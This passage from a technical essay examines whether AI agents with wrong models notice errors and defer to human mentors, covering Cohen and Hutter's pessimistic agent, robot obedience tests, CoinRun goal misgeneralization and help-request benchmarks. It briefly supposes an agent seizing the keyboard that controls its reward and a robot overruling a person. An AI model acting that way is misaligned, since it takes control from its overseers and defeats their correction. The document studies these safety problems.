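Another version of the bound limits the errors still to come after a given history. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a picture that takes a million bits to describe and appears repeatedly. Before the picture first appears, the limit is in the hundreds of thousands. After one look it is tiny, because "repeat that picture" is a very short program. If the future is very different from the past, the history helps little and the limit stays high. They observe that the bound therefore allows for failures of Hume's uniformity of nature, through the extra bits needed to describe the future. The agent can't use the bound to tell whether such a change is coming, though, because the limit depends on the description length of the true environment given the history, and the agent doesn't know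 which environment is true.

The guarantee is also much weaker for an agent that only approximates the ideal predictor, as any trained neural network would. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) measures how much worse the approximation predicts by η, its extra log loss in bits, averaged over sequences drawn from the prior. The paper proves that in a world with prior weight w, the approximation can add an error proportional to η/w.

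Their proof applies to the two-hypothesis controller. Under the controller's prior, a record of 12,000 clean cycles followed by a failure has about a one in a million chance. Suppose an approximate predictor matches the ideal one everywhere except after that record, where it predicts the next 1,048 cycles by tossing a fair coin. Training would hardly penalise this, because the record almost never occurs, and η is only about a thousandth of a bit. But in the fixed-count world the record is certain to occur, and each coin toss adds a squared error of one half, for a total of 524. The ideal predictor would have recovered after a single failure.

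Li and Teng find that the added error, averaged over all worlds weighted by the prior, is only proportional to η. Such a predictor could therefore look almost perfect in a test on typical worlds.

### A truth with no weight

If the true environment has a weight of zero, ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. Solomonoff's class makes this unlikely by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Some environments outside the class also cause little error. For example, if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, there are computable biases as close to it as anyone likes. Rathmanner and Hutter add that if any computable method learns to predict an environment well, Solomonoff's does too.

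No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, however, so a working agent has to use a smaller class of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter don't think this is a problem for the prior, because a newly proposed hypothesis gets the weight its length would have given it from the start, updated on all the old evidence. With this rule, the agent can work out how much to believe a new hypothesis, but not when to look for one. Safety theorems built on this prior, including Ebtekar and Cohen's, assume that the true environment already has a positive weight.

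A simplicity prior ranks only the hypotheses that an agent has. The original valve controller has two, that the valve never fails and that it fails once in a hundred cycles. Suppose its designer replaces the equal priors with weights based on length. Even if one hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the other, whichever it is, the controller's credence in "never fails" after 10,000 clean cycles is within 10⁻³⁷ of 1. The fixed-count hypothesis would take only 20 more bits to write than "never fails", but the controller doesn't have it. The prior gives the other two the same odds whether or not the true hypothesis is missing.

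## The argument that the agent will notice its error and defer

A simplicity prior can't favour a hypothesis that the agent doesn't have, so a designer who worries about a missing one may want to rely on deference instead. The hope is that an agent with a wrong model will find out in time and hand control to its mentor. The argument has four premises:

1. If the hypothesis class is wrong in a way that matters, the agent's record shows this before the agent's next consequential act.
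2. Once the record shows it, the self-check raises an alarm.
3. Once the alarm goes off, the agent defers to its mentor.
4. The mentor then acts safely.

If all four are true, a misspecified agent does no harm.

### Testing the premises

The record doesn't always show the error in time. In the fixed-count world, the act that matters is starting cycle 12,001, and until then the record is identical to the never-fail world's. A valve that fails once in 100,000 cycles also gives no warning, because its record is clean until the first failure.

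Some errors do show up early, as the drift of the Patriot's range gate did. In such cases, small errors come before large ones and somebody records them.

Even when the evidence is in the record, the agent may be slow to detect its error. Suppose a valve drips on 2% of cycles, but the rate in the agent's model is 1%. If the agent repeats its check after every cycle, it needs a strict threshold to avoid eventually raising a false alarm. Under one standard rule, it raises an alarm only once the data are at least 20 times as probable under a stated alternative as under its model, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. Even if the stated alternative is exactly right, this takes roughly 770 cycles, during which the valve drips about 15 times. That delay is acceptable for drips, but not for events an operator would want to prevent the first time.

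Designers can make sure an alarm leads to deference by wiring it to the operator's phone. They have to do this deliberately, because a surprised agent can also switch to another hypothesis and carry on, as the original valve controller would after a leak.

The argument must also show that the mentor will act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it when acting alone. An operator who takes over on cycle 12,001 and knows only that the valve has never leaked will probably run the cycle too. The operator helps if they know the seal's rated life or open the valve to inspect the seal, because either would give them information that isn't in the agent's record.

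### Noticing eventually

A weaker claim is that the agent will eventually notice its error, and this is often true. The controller with the fixed-count valve can notice on cycle 12,001, and the one with the random valve will wait 100,000 cycles on average.

Whether it is good enough for the agent to notice its error after the first failure depends on how much damage that failure does. Suppose a call to the operator is a loss of one unit and a leak is a loss of 100. A controller that runs 12,000 cycles alone and then has one leak loses 100 units, while one that calls the operator every cycle loses 12,000, so noticing late is the better policy. If a leak is a loss of ten million units, calling every cycle is far better. If the leak destroys the plant, the agent has no later cycles in which to use what it learned.

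Many theorems about learning guarantee only eventual success, and a disaster can have little effect on a long-run average. A single loss of ten million units, spread over ten billion cycles, averages a thousandth of a unit per cycle. A regret bound is a limit on how much reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Cohen and Hutter note that nobody can prove one for general environments, because an environment may contain traps, which are situations the agent can't get out of. The agent can then lose all future reward through one wrong action, and it may have had no way to tell which action was wrong.

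### A robot that tests its model of a person

Milli and colleagues proposed a test of this general form in 2017. At each step in their model, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot assumes that the person cares about a weighted sum of certain features of each action. It estimates the weights from past orders, then takes the action that scores best. If it has the right features, it can do better than a robot that always obeys, because people sometimes give bad orders, but if it lacks a feature, it obeys less than it should and can do worse.

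Their test uses a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A robot that estimates the weights from a single order will obey that order if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. So if the robot considers each order alone and still often disagrees with it, the robot is probably missing a feature.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between routes of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and considers only travel time. The person orders the 20-minute route because it avoids the stairs. The 10-minute route would be best if the person disliked long trips, and the 30-minute route would be best if they liked them. No weight on time makes the 20-minute route the single best choice, so the order shows that the robot's model is missing something.

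In the experiment, the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and calculates the share it would have followed under this single-order rule. If that share is noticeably below one, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimates. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot with this test did better than the robot without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

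The test can catch a missing feature only if it affects at least one of those first ten orders. Suppose the missing feature is ice on the road and it matters to one order in 1,000. The chance that it affects any of the first ten is about 1%. The robot doesn't repeat the test, so it will probably pass in summer and overrule the person in winter.

A robot can also pass the test because its model is too flexible. If the delivery robot knows how noisy each route is as well as how long it takes, then in almost every case each of the three routes is best under some combination of weights. The robot will agree with the order for the 20-minute route and may conclude that the person likes quiet. Similarly, when the simulated robots have ten actions and nine features that vary independently, every order is best under some weights, so a robot that lacked just one of the ten features would pass. Milli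 and colleagues recommend giving robots more features because a robot with unnecessary features errs towards obedience. This advice is reasonable, but the extra features also make the test less likely to detect any that are still missing.

They add that the test depends on the maximum-likelihood estimate. For a robot that follows the optimal Bayesian policy, they knew of no similarly simple property to check.

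Later work made the response more gradual. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot learns less from a physical correction that it can't explain. The paper calls this a first step, because ideally the robot would also identify the missing feature and add it to its model. Bobu and colleagues extended the idea to full demonstrations. They say that a more expressive model will more often explain an input that it shouldn't. The only remedy they see is much more human input, because with enough inputs no single hypothesis will explain them all, even if each input fits some hypothesis. This is reasonable for a robot that holds a cup too high, since the person can keep correcting it.

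### Economic agents that test their own models

Economists have studied agents that suspect their models of being wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent with a set Q of models, such as a central bank's theories of inflation. The agent updates its credences by Bayes' rule, but it also tracks how badly the whole set fits. After t periods, its concern for misspecification is

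$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\max_{p\in N}p(\text{data})}{\max_{q\in Q}q(\text{data})}$$

where N is a broader set of distributions that includes the true one, and c is a positive constant. The fraction compares the best fit available in N with the best fit among the agent's own models. To evaluate an action, the agent considers the worst outcome distribution near each of its models, and a larger λ makes it look further away.

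Lanzani illustrates the need for this with a bet. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent has only two models of it, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance. The agent can bet one unit on heads or tails, or decline to bet. The 40% model fits the data better, so an ordinary Bayesian ends up always betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 units per flip. For the agent with the extra term, the logarithm of the ratio, divided by t, settles at about 0.081. Under the 40% model, betting on tails stops looking worthwhile once λ exceeds about 0.405, so if c is below 0.2, the agent eventually stops betting.

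Lanzani proves that a suitable c gives two guarantees for a class of decision problems where the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could have guaranteed whatever the outcomes, and if its models are right, it does almost as well as possible. For some problems, any rule that reacts much more weakly or strongly to a poor fit lacks at least one of these guarantees.

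This self-check has a proof behind it, but the proof applies only to worlds that don't change over time. Lanzani assumes that each action's outcomes follow the same distribution every time, and notes that this makes the extent of misspecification constant and measurable. A valve that works 12,000 times and then fails breaks this assumption. The theory also excludes any model that gives zero probability to something that can happen, as "never fails" does for a valve that can fail. Finally, the guarantee concerns the average payoff over unlimited time, which a single explosion doesn't change.

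The theory also predicts that an agent will become less concerned when it takes a cautious action and its models explain the results well. It may then move to a riskier action, and become cautious again if the results surprise it. Lanzani uses this to explain cycles in monetary policy, where a central bank can reverse a mistake. In a plant, the riskier action might cause irreversible damage before the agent becomes cautious again.

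### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a mentor, but they don't claim that the agent can detect a missing hypothesis. They assume that the true environment μ is in the agent's class and has a positive prior weight. They assume the same about the mentor's policy and a second class of possible mentors.

At each step, the agent ranks its environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β. If β is 0.95, the resulting set holds more than 95% of the agent's credence. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case in that set:

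$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

Here 𝓜ᵝₜ is the set of environments, and V is the expected reward from following policy π in environment ν after history h. V is scaled from zero to one and gives later rewards less weight. Raising β adds less probable environments to the set, which can lower the worst case but cannot raise it.

An agent like this avoids anything new, so it needs some way to learn from its mentor. To decide whether to defer, it samples one environment and one model of the mentor according to its credences, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that environment. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

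This rule compares the environments in the agent's class with each other but doesn't test whether any of them fits the past data. If all of them are wrong, the agent has no particular reason to defer.

### Merging of opinions

The theorems about this agent's performance rest on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. Under this lemma, with probability one, all the environments in the top set eventually make almost the same predictions as the true environment, over the entire future and under the policy the agent actually follows. Their inspiration was a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, under which a forecaster who gives some probability to everything that can happen will reach the right forecasts, given enough data.

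In outline, each environment in the class either makes predictions that converge to the truth or loses all its weight in the limit. The limiting weights add up to one, so credence doesn't keep shifting to new environments. From some time on, the top set therefore contains only environments from a finite list, all of which make predictions that converge to the truth.

The proof depends on μ being in the class, because it uses the fact that the agent's overall prediction gives every record at least w(μ) times its true probability. If w(μ) is zero, this bound is trivial, since every probability is at least zero. The environments the agent gives the most weight may still come to agree with each other without agreeing with the world.

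Even with μ in the class, the lemma doesn't establish when a wrong environment will lose its weight. Suppose the valve will fail on cycle 12,001, and the agent's class contains both this environment and "never fails". For the first 12,000 cycles, the two are at the greatest possible distance from each other because their long-run predictions are incompatible, yet "never fails" ranks first. It loses all its weight when the valve fails on cycle 12,001, which is consistent with the lemma but too late to prevent the accident.

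Cohen and Hutter show that, in the limit, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and the probability that the agent defers goes to zero. Both results again require that the true environment and the mentor's policy are in the agent's classes.

In a comment under the forum post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's design, Rohin Shah summarised the second result as the agent querying its mentor "finitely many times", while warning that he hadn't tried to follow all the mathematics. The theorem shows only that the probability of a query goes to zero, which doesn't guarantee a finite number of queries. If the probability on step t were 1/t, for example, it would go to zero, but the expected number of queries would grow without limit, reaching about 14 after a million steps. Even the weaker result is troubling for safety, because the agent will rarely be querying its mentor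 when a late failure comes.

### Respecting precedent

The main safety result, which Cohen and Hutter call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, doesn't require the agent to notice anything. It concerns an event E that an action can cause, such as "the controller starts the valve's 12,001st cycle". Under the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already chosen an action that caused it.

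The proof constructs an environment μ_E that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before E, the two produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so the odds between them stay at the prior odds. Unchanging odds prevented the valve controller from learning about a switch, but here they are useful because the agent can never learn from experience that E is harmless. As long as μ_E stays in the top set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will do something else or, if nothing else is better, call its mentor.

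To keep μ_E in the set, β has to be high enough. Let c_E be the ratio of its prior weight to that of μ. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

If w(μ) is one tenth and c_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within a billionth of 1.

The designer needs only a limit on how hard it would be to compute whether E has occurred. Neither the designer nor the agent needs a definition of E. If it is similarly easy to compute which actions the mentor would never take, then the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as β approaches 1. An agent whose operator would never run a seal past its rated life would then probably not do so either.

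This theorem depends on the true environment, μ, in two places. The bound has w(μ) in its denominator, so it guarantees nothing when w(μ) is zero. The theorem also uses μ_E, which matches μ exactly until E. If the class has no accurate copy of the world, there is no reason to expect it to contain an accurate copy with a disaster added.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal example of how pessimism could help with rewards. Suppose an agent in Oxford has two hypotheses: its reward depends either on how satisfied its operators are or on what someone types at a certain keyboard. Both predict the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its top set would expect that, in the worst case, seizing the keyboard would annoy the operators and lower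 its reward. It doesn't need to test which hypothesis is right, but its top set must include the one about the operators.

### Taking the switch out of the class

The valve example shows what happens when the relevant environment is missing. Suppose Cohen and Hutter's agent has nine environments with equal priors. In one, the valve never fails. In each of the other eight, it has a fixed chance of failing on each cycle, ranging from one in 100 to one in a billion by factors of ten. The real valve will fail on cycle 12,001, but the nine environments don't include one where it fails after a fixed number of cycles.

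Suppose each clean cycle earns 0.8 and a failure leaves the plant earning 0.01 forever. A reward one cycle later counts for 1% less, β is 0.95, and the random margin is equally likely to be anything between zero and two. The agent expects the operator to run the valve as it would itself. As the clean cycles accumulate, its calls become rarer:

| Clean cycles so far | Highest failure chance in the top set | Worst-case value | Chance of calling the operator |
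|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.403 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.728 | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.792 | 0.4% |
| 12,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.799 | 0.03% |

By cycle 12,001, every environment in the top set predicts that the next cycle is almost certainly safe. The probability that the agent calls the operator has fallen from one in six at the start to about one in 3,200. Suppose the operator would have replaced the worn seal. Even if the agent had predicted this, it would have been no more likely to call, because in its nine environments a new seal costs money and prevents nothing.

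Even if the plant survives and keeps fitting new valves of the same type, the agent still won't notice its error. The valves will fail once every 12,001 cycles, and the best fit among the agent's nine environments is the one with a failure chance of one in 10,000 per cycle. Once the agent gives that environment nearly all its credence, its worst-case value matches the value it expects from calling the operator. It then has almost no reason to call, and each new valve fails at the same point. A separate check on the spacing between failures would catch the error after a few of them.

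Suppose the class also contains the missing environments, one for a failure on each of the first 16,384 cycles, each with about a millionth of the weight of "never fails". At a β of 0.95, almost nothing changes, because the top set fills up before it reaches them. At a β of 0.9999999, the set includes "the valve fails on this cycle" on each of those cycles. If shutting the plant for one cycle earns 0.1, the agent will shut it or call the operator on cycle 12,001, which prevents the accident, but it will also do so on each of the other 16,383 cycles.

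Cohen acknowledges in the post that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe. Shah put this more strongly, warning that the agent might always defer. If μ is in the class and β is fixed below 1, the theorem on queries rules that out in the long run, though it still allows the agent to defer for the whole working life of a valve.

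### When the truth has little weight

The restored class satisfies realizability, but at a β of 0.95 the agent still runs cycle 12,001. This suggests the objection that the outcome in practice depends on whether some rival fits the same data and has more prior weight, not on whether the class contains the truth. A learner that simply adopts its most probable hypothesis will adopt the rival, whether the truth has a weight of one in a million or zero.

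A Bayesian can reply that realizability is a matter of degree. As the formula above shows, the guarantees get weaker as the prior weight of the truth gets smaller. This amounts to treating the true environment as a random draw from the agent's prior. If the prior gives a valve a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on cycle 12,001, and valves do fail then at that rate, ignoring the possibility is a reasonable bet in most plants. The same reasoning would cover training if developers trained an agent on environments drawn from the prior and then deployed it in another draw, because nothing would systematically distinguish deployment from training.

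This reply is correct, but it requires a stronger assumption. The prior must include dangerous environments and weight them by how often they occur in the real world. A controller whose prior came from valves in general would be badly wrong in a plant whose supplier builds every seal to last 12,000 cycles. Its clean record couldn't correct the prior, because the odds between the two hypotheses don't change until the seal fails.

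Cohen and Hutter suggest raising the weight of the truth by letting the mentor choose the first N actions, then using the agent's credences at the end of that period as its new prior. This works against rivals that the mentor's data refute, but it doesn't change the truth's weight relative to a rival that agrees with it throughout those N steps. After 10,000 cycles with the operator at the controls, "fails on cycle 12,001" would still be about a million times less probable than "never fails".

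### The price of a large enough class

Cohen and Hutter address the problem of a missing environment by using a class so broad that they call the assumption that it contains the true environment "innocuous". The class includes a valve that fails on any given cycle, but they can't promise that computing credences over it is practical. For the safety theorem, they use a smaller class, containing every environment that a program can simulate within a chosen limit on time and memory. The theorem therefore requires the true environment to fall within that limit. A tighter limit reduces the computation needed but makes the class more likely to exclude the true environment.

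Planning takes a lot of computation even with a small class. The algorithm in their appendix looks ahead until later rewards hardly count, and considers every possible sequence of events up to that point. For the valve controller, with rewards that count for 1% less each cycle and a tolerance of 0.01, it would look 459 cycles ahead. With two possible actions and two possible outcomes per cycle, it would have to consider about 10²⁷⁶ sequences.

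Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will keep their results in practice, or perhaps even in theory. In the post, Cohen is more doubtful and says people may never find an approximation that preserves the safety results. One idea in the post is to replace the worst case over all environments with an adversary, which would search for a simple environment that fits the past but in which the agent's plan would do badly.

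A capable adversary would quickly propose that the valve will fail on the next cycle. It could propose this before every cycle, so someone would still have to decide how simple an environment must be for the agent to take it seriously. The adversary must also be able to express the danger. If it could search only among environments where the chance of failure is constant, it would never propose that the chance changes, and the agent would run cycle 12,001 alone.

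## Trained networks whose data fit two rules

Unlike the valve controller, a neural network has no short list of hypotheses that someone could read to see what is missing. Training adjusts the network's weights until it earns a high reward or fits the data, and several rules may do that equally well. Developers often find out which rule the network learned only when it meets a situation where the rules give different answers.

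### The coin at the right-hand end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game. The agents started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the level. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

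The rules "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward throughout training. On these levels, an environment that rewards getting the coin and one that rewards reaching the right-hand end are observationally equivalent, whatever the agent does. Even a thousand times as much training on the same kind of level would not have distinguished the two.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

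An average score can hide the problem, because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that used the same training set-up, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The follow-up suggests that the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

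The training levels also fit a third rule, "go to the wall". The network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward to come. Across 950 game images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. So the actor had learned from the same data to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

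In another experiment, agents earned rewards for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a mistake if the designer wanted lines, but the training data didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

### Breaking the tie in training

Developers can vary the training levels so that the data no longer fit both rules. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

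A network may keep the wrong rule even after some of its training data contradict it. In one maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. A Bayesian agent considering both "the cheese gives the reward" and "the corner gives the reward" would have rejected the second as soon as it found a reward elsewhere. Training corrects a network's rule less strongly when the rule is nearly right, because the network loses little reward by following it.

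In a game with keys and chests, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The training data did distinguish "collect keys" from "open chests", though only weakly, and the network learned something close to the wrong rule.

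Varying the training data also requires someone to know what to vary. A developer who moves the coin already suspects that the agent might be ignoring it.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

A self-check should catch a misplaced coin more easily than a valve about to fail, because the agent can see the coin before running past it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent would use this warning to ask for help in time.

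One agent was trained on the usual levels, and a second, the mentor, on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step. Each trigger for asking for help was tested on 1,000 levels, and the triggers were compared at equal rates of asking.

Five triggers used the probabilities the network gave to its possible actions, on the theory that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be less sure what to do. One made the agent ask when its most probable action had a low probability, and another when the action it had just picked did. Two more did the same with the raw scores behind those probabilities. The fifth used entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. The thresholds came from the training levels. For example, the threshold might be the value that the agent's highest probability fell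 below on 20% of training steps, which made the agent ask on about 20% of test steps.

All five triggers helped the agent get the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became unsure only when the level failed to end as expected. If passing the coin had caused irreversible harm, most of these requests would have come too late.

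They also tried two triggers based on Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal data look like and scores new inputs by how far they are from normal. The first applied it to the raw screen image and did barely better than the other five triggers. The second applied it to the network's internal representation of the screen and did clearly better, but its requests still did not correlate with the coin appearing in the middle.

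Asking for help at random worked significantly better than the five triggers based on action probabilities, and about as well as the two based on Deep SVDD. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps before it passes the coin. If it asks with a 10% chance at each step, it has an 88% chance of asking at least once before it passes the coin, while an agent that asks only at the wall always asks too late. Asking at random helped the valve controller much less, because the operator had to be there for one particular cycle, whereas the mentor in CoinRun can steer the agent at many points on the way to the coin.

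To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which developers usually can't do. One took the screen as input and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation as input and asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both did far better than all the other methods.

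Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the second controller might have missed information that the representation contained, but it fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no effect on the critic. If the inference is right, no trigger computed from that representation can respond to the coin, for the same reason that no self-check can distinguish two worlds that produce the same record. Training did not require the network to represent the coin separately, because going right always led to it.

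Even a perfect coin detector would show only that the level was unlike those in training. That is a good reason to call the mentor, but the agent could not determine from the detector whether the reward was at the coin or at the end of the level.

### Later benchmarks

Most of the same researchers then tested the problem more widely in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, across 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agents had mastered their training tasks without working with the expert, and then faced unfamiliar tasks with a penalty for each step the expert controlled.

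No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. As an upper bound, Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the test tasks and the expert. These policies did substantially better than the realistic methods in ten environments, so the realistic methods could have asked at better times. In 15 of the 19, the upper-bound policies did better when they could see the raw observations than when they had only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that internal signals are also weak outside CoinRun. However, the experts were simulated and the penalty for asking was fixed, which is simpler than working with a busy person.

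*HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether AI coding agents notice missing information and ask for it. Trained annotators started with well-specified programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five important pieces of information in each. The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only if the question addressed one of these gaps. Leading models completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Some had confident but wrong beliefs and never detected a gap, while others recognised that they were uncertain and still failed.

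The benchmark tests for missing instructions, which is a different problem from having learned the wrong rule. An agent can sometimes see that a specification leaves out a detail such as a date format, but it can't tell from CoinRun's training levels that "go right" is incomplete.

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on a reward that combined how many of its questions addressed a real gap with how many of the gaps it asked about. The model learned to ask better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. This is encouraging for gaps that developers know how to create. Training a CoinRun agent in the same way would require levels where the coin is not at the end, and ordinary training on those levels would largely fix the agent's goal anyway.

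### Ensembles that agree and ensembles trained to disagree

Training several networks and measuring their disagreement is another way to look for an error, but it can also miss one. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in multiple training runs with different random starting points. Five such agents would all run past the coin, and their agreement would look like confidence. Even if one training run in twenty produced an agent that went for the coin, an ensemble of five would have only a 23% chance of containing at least one.

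Some disagreement within an ensemble is not enough either, because it may concern the wrong feature. CoinRun's actor and critic differ over the passable wall, but neither is much affected by the coin. A check that compared them could flag the wall and miss the coin.

A developer can instead train predictors to disagree. Suppose two networks, f₁ and f₂, each look at an image from CoinRun and predict whether the agent is about to get a reward. The developer has labelled images from training, which show whether a reward followed, and unlabelled images from new levels, which don't. Training then minimises

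$$L(f_1)+L(f_2)+\lambda\,A(f_1,f_2)$$

where L is a network's error on the labelled images, A is how often the two agree on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how hard to push them apart. Both networks must still fit the training data, but they gain by giving different answers wherever those data leave a choice.

| Position of the agent | Appears in training | Prediction of "the coin gives the reward" | Prediction of "the right-hand end gives the reward" |
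|---|---|---|---|
| At a coin at the right-hand end | Yes | Reward | Reward |
| At neither | Yes | No reward | No reward |
| At a coin in the middle | No | Reward | No reward |
| At the right-hand end, with no coin | No | No reward | Reward |

This works only if the unlabelled images include some from the last two rows of the table. The networks can then learn one rule each, which reduces their agreement. When the agent later sees a coin in the middle of a level, their disagreement can trigger a call to the mentor, and a single answer would be enough to decide between the two rules. If all the unlabelled images come from ordinary levels, the two rules make the same predictions on them, so the networks can disagree only by making errors or by responding differently to irrelevant details.

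If the new levels have different background colours as well as moved coins, the networks might disagree about the backgrounds and still agree about the coin. Training more networks makes it more likely that some will disagree about the coin, but each disagreement about something irrelevant adds needless calls to the mentor.

*CoinRun* describes an agent, called ACE, that continued to learn on levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any information about rewards there. The researchers report that it learned the correct goal. ACE could learn from those levels that the coin is not always at the end of the level, but not which of the two was rewarded, so something in the algorithm's design must have favoured the coin.

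Training predictors to disagree helps less against a delayed failure. An engineer could train the valve controller's predictors to disagree about every cycle after the 10,000th while still fitting the recorded data, but the controller would then call the operator on every one of those cycles.

### Whether the best-fitting model is the true one

Researchers face a similar problem when they use neural networks to explain human vision. They often treat the network that best predicts people's judgments as the best account of how people see. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this inference in simulations where they knew the right answer.

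They used a dataset of millions of human judgments about photographs of everyday objects. In each trial, a person saw three images and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices, researchers take a network's internal representation of each image and fit a linear transformation that rescales and mixes its features. If S_bc is the resulting similarity between images b and c, the predicted probability that a person picks image a is

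$$P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{bc}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{ab}/T}}$$

where T controls how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan fitted twenty vision networks to the human data in this way, and set T for each so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's.

The researchers then used one network to generate artificial judgments and fitted all twenty networks to them from scratch, including the one that generated them. They picked the network that best predicted further artificial judgments on images not used in the fitting. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network in turn as the source.

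The true source was among the candidate networks, and picking one at random would identify it 5% of the time. The best-fitting network was the true source less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgments, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million.

Some networks also won wrongly more often than others. One version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, repeatedly won on data that other networks had generated. A win by such a network is weaker evidence that it generated the data. Suppose all twenty networks are equally likely to be the source, and one of them always wins on its own data and wins 10% of the time on data from each of the others. When that network wins, the chance that it generated the data is only about 34%.

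The linear transformation caused much of the problem because it can make quite different networks produce similar predictions. Limiting every network to the same number of features did not improve the results. Restricting the transformation made the networks easier to tell apart but worsened their predictions of human judgments. With the most flexible transformation, several networks predicted the real human data almost as well as the variability in people's answers allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

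The data separate these networks only weakly, whereas CoinRun's training levels do not separate the two rules at all. If all twenty networks had made the same predictions, the chance of identifying the source would have stayed at 5% with any amount of data. It rose, but the gains levelled off, and the simulations do not show what would happen with unlimited data. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the networks disagree, which should separate them faster than more images of the same kind. They also note that in real studies of human vision the true model is not among the candidates, so a method that can find the true model in a simulation may still fail to do so with human data.

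## Guarantees that do not need the agent to notice its error

A method for picking the true model from a list can't help an agent whose list doesn't include that model. A designer who expects this problem can look for a guarantee that holds whether or not the agent notices its error. Instead of detection, any such guarantee has to rely on an assumption, such as that a mentor is always safe or that similar situations call for similar actions. The valve that fails on cycle 12,001 is a useful test of each assumption.

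### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

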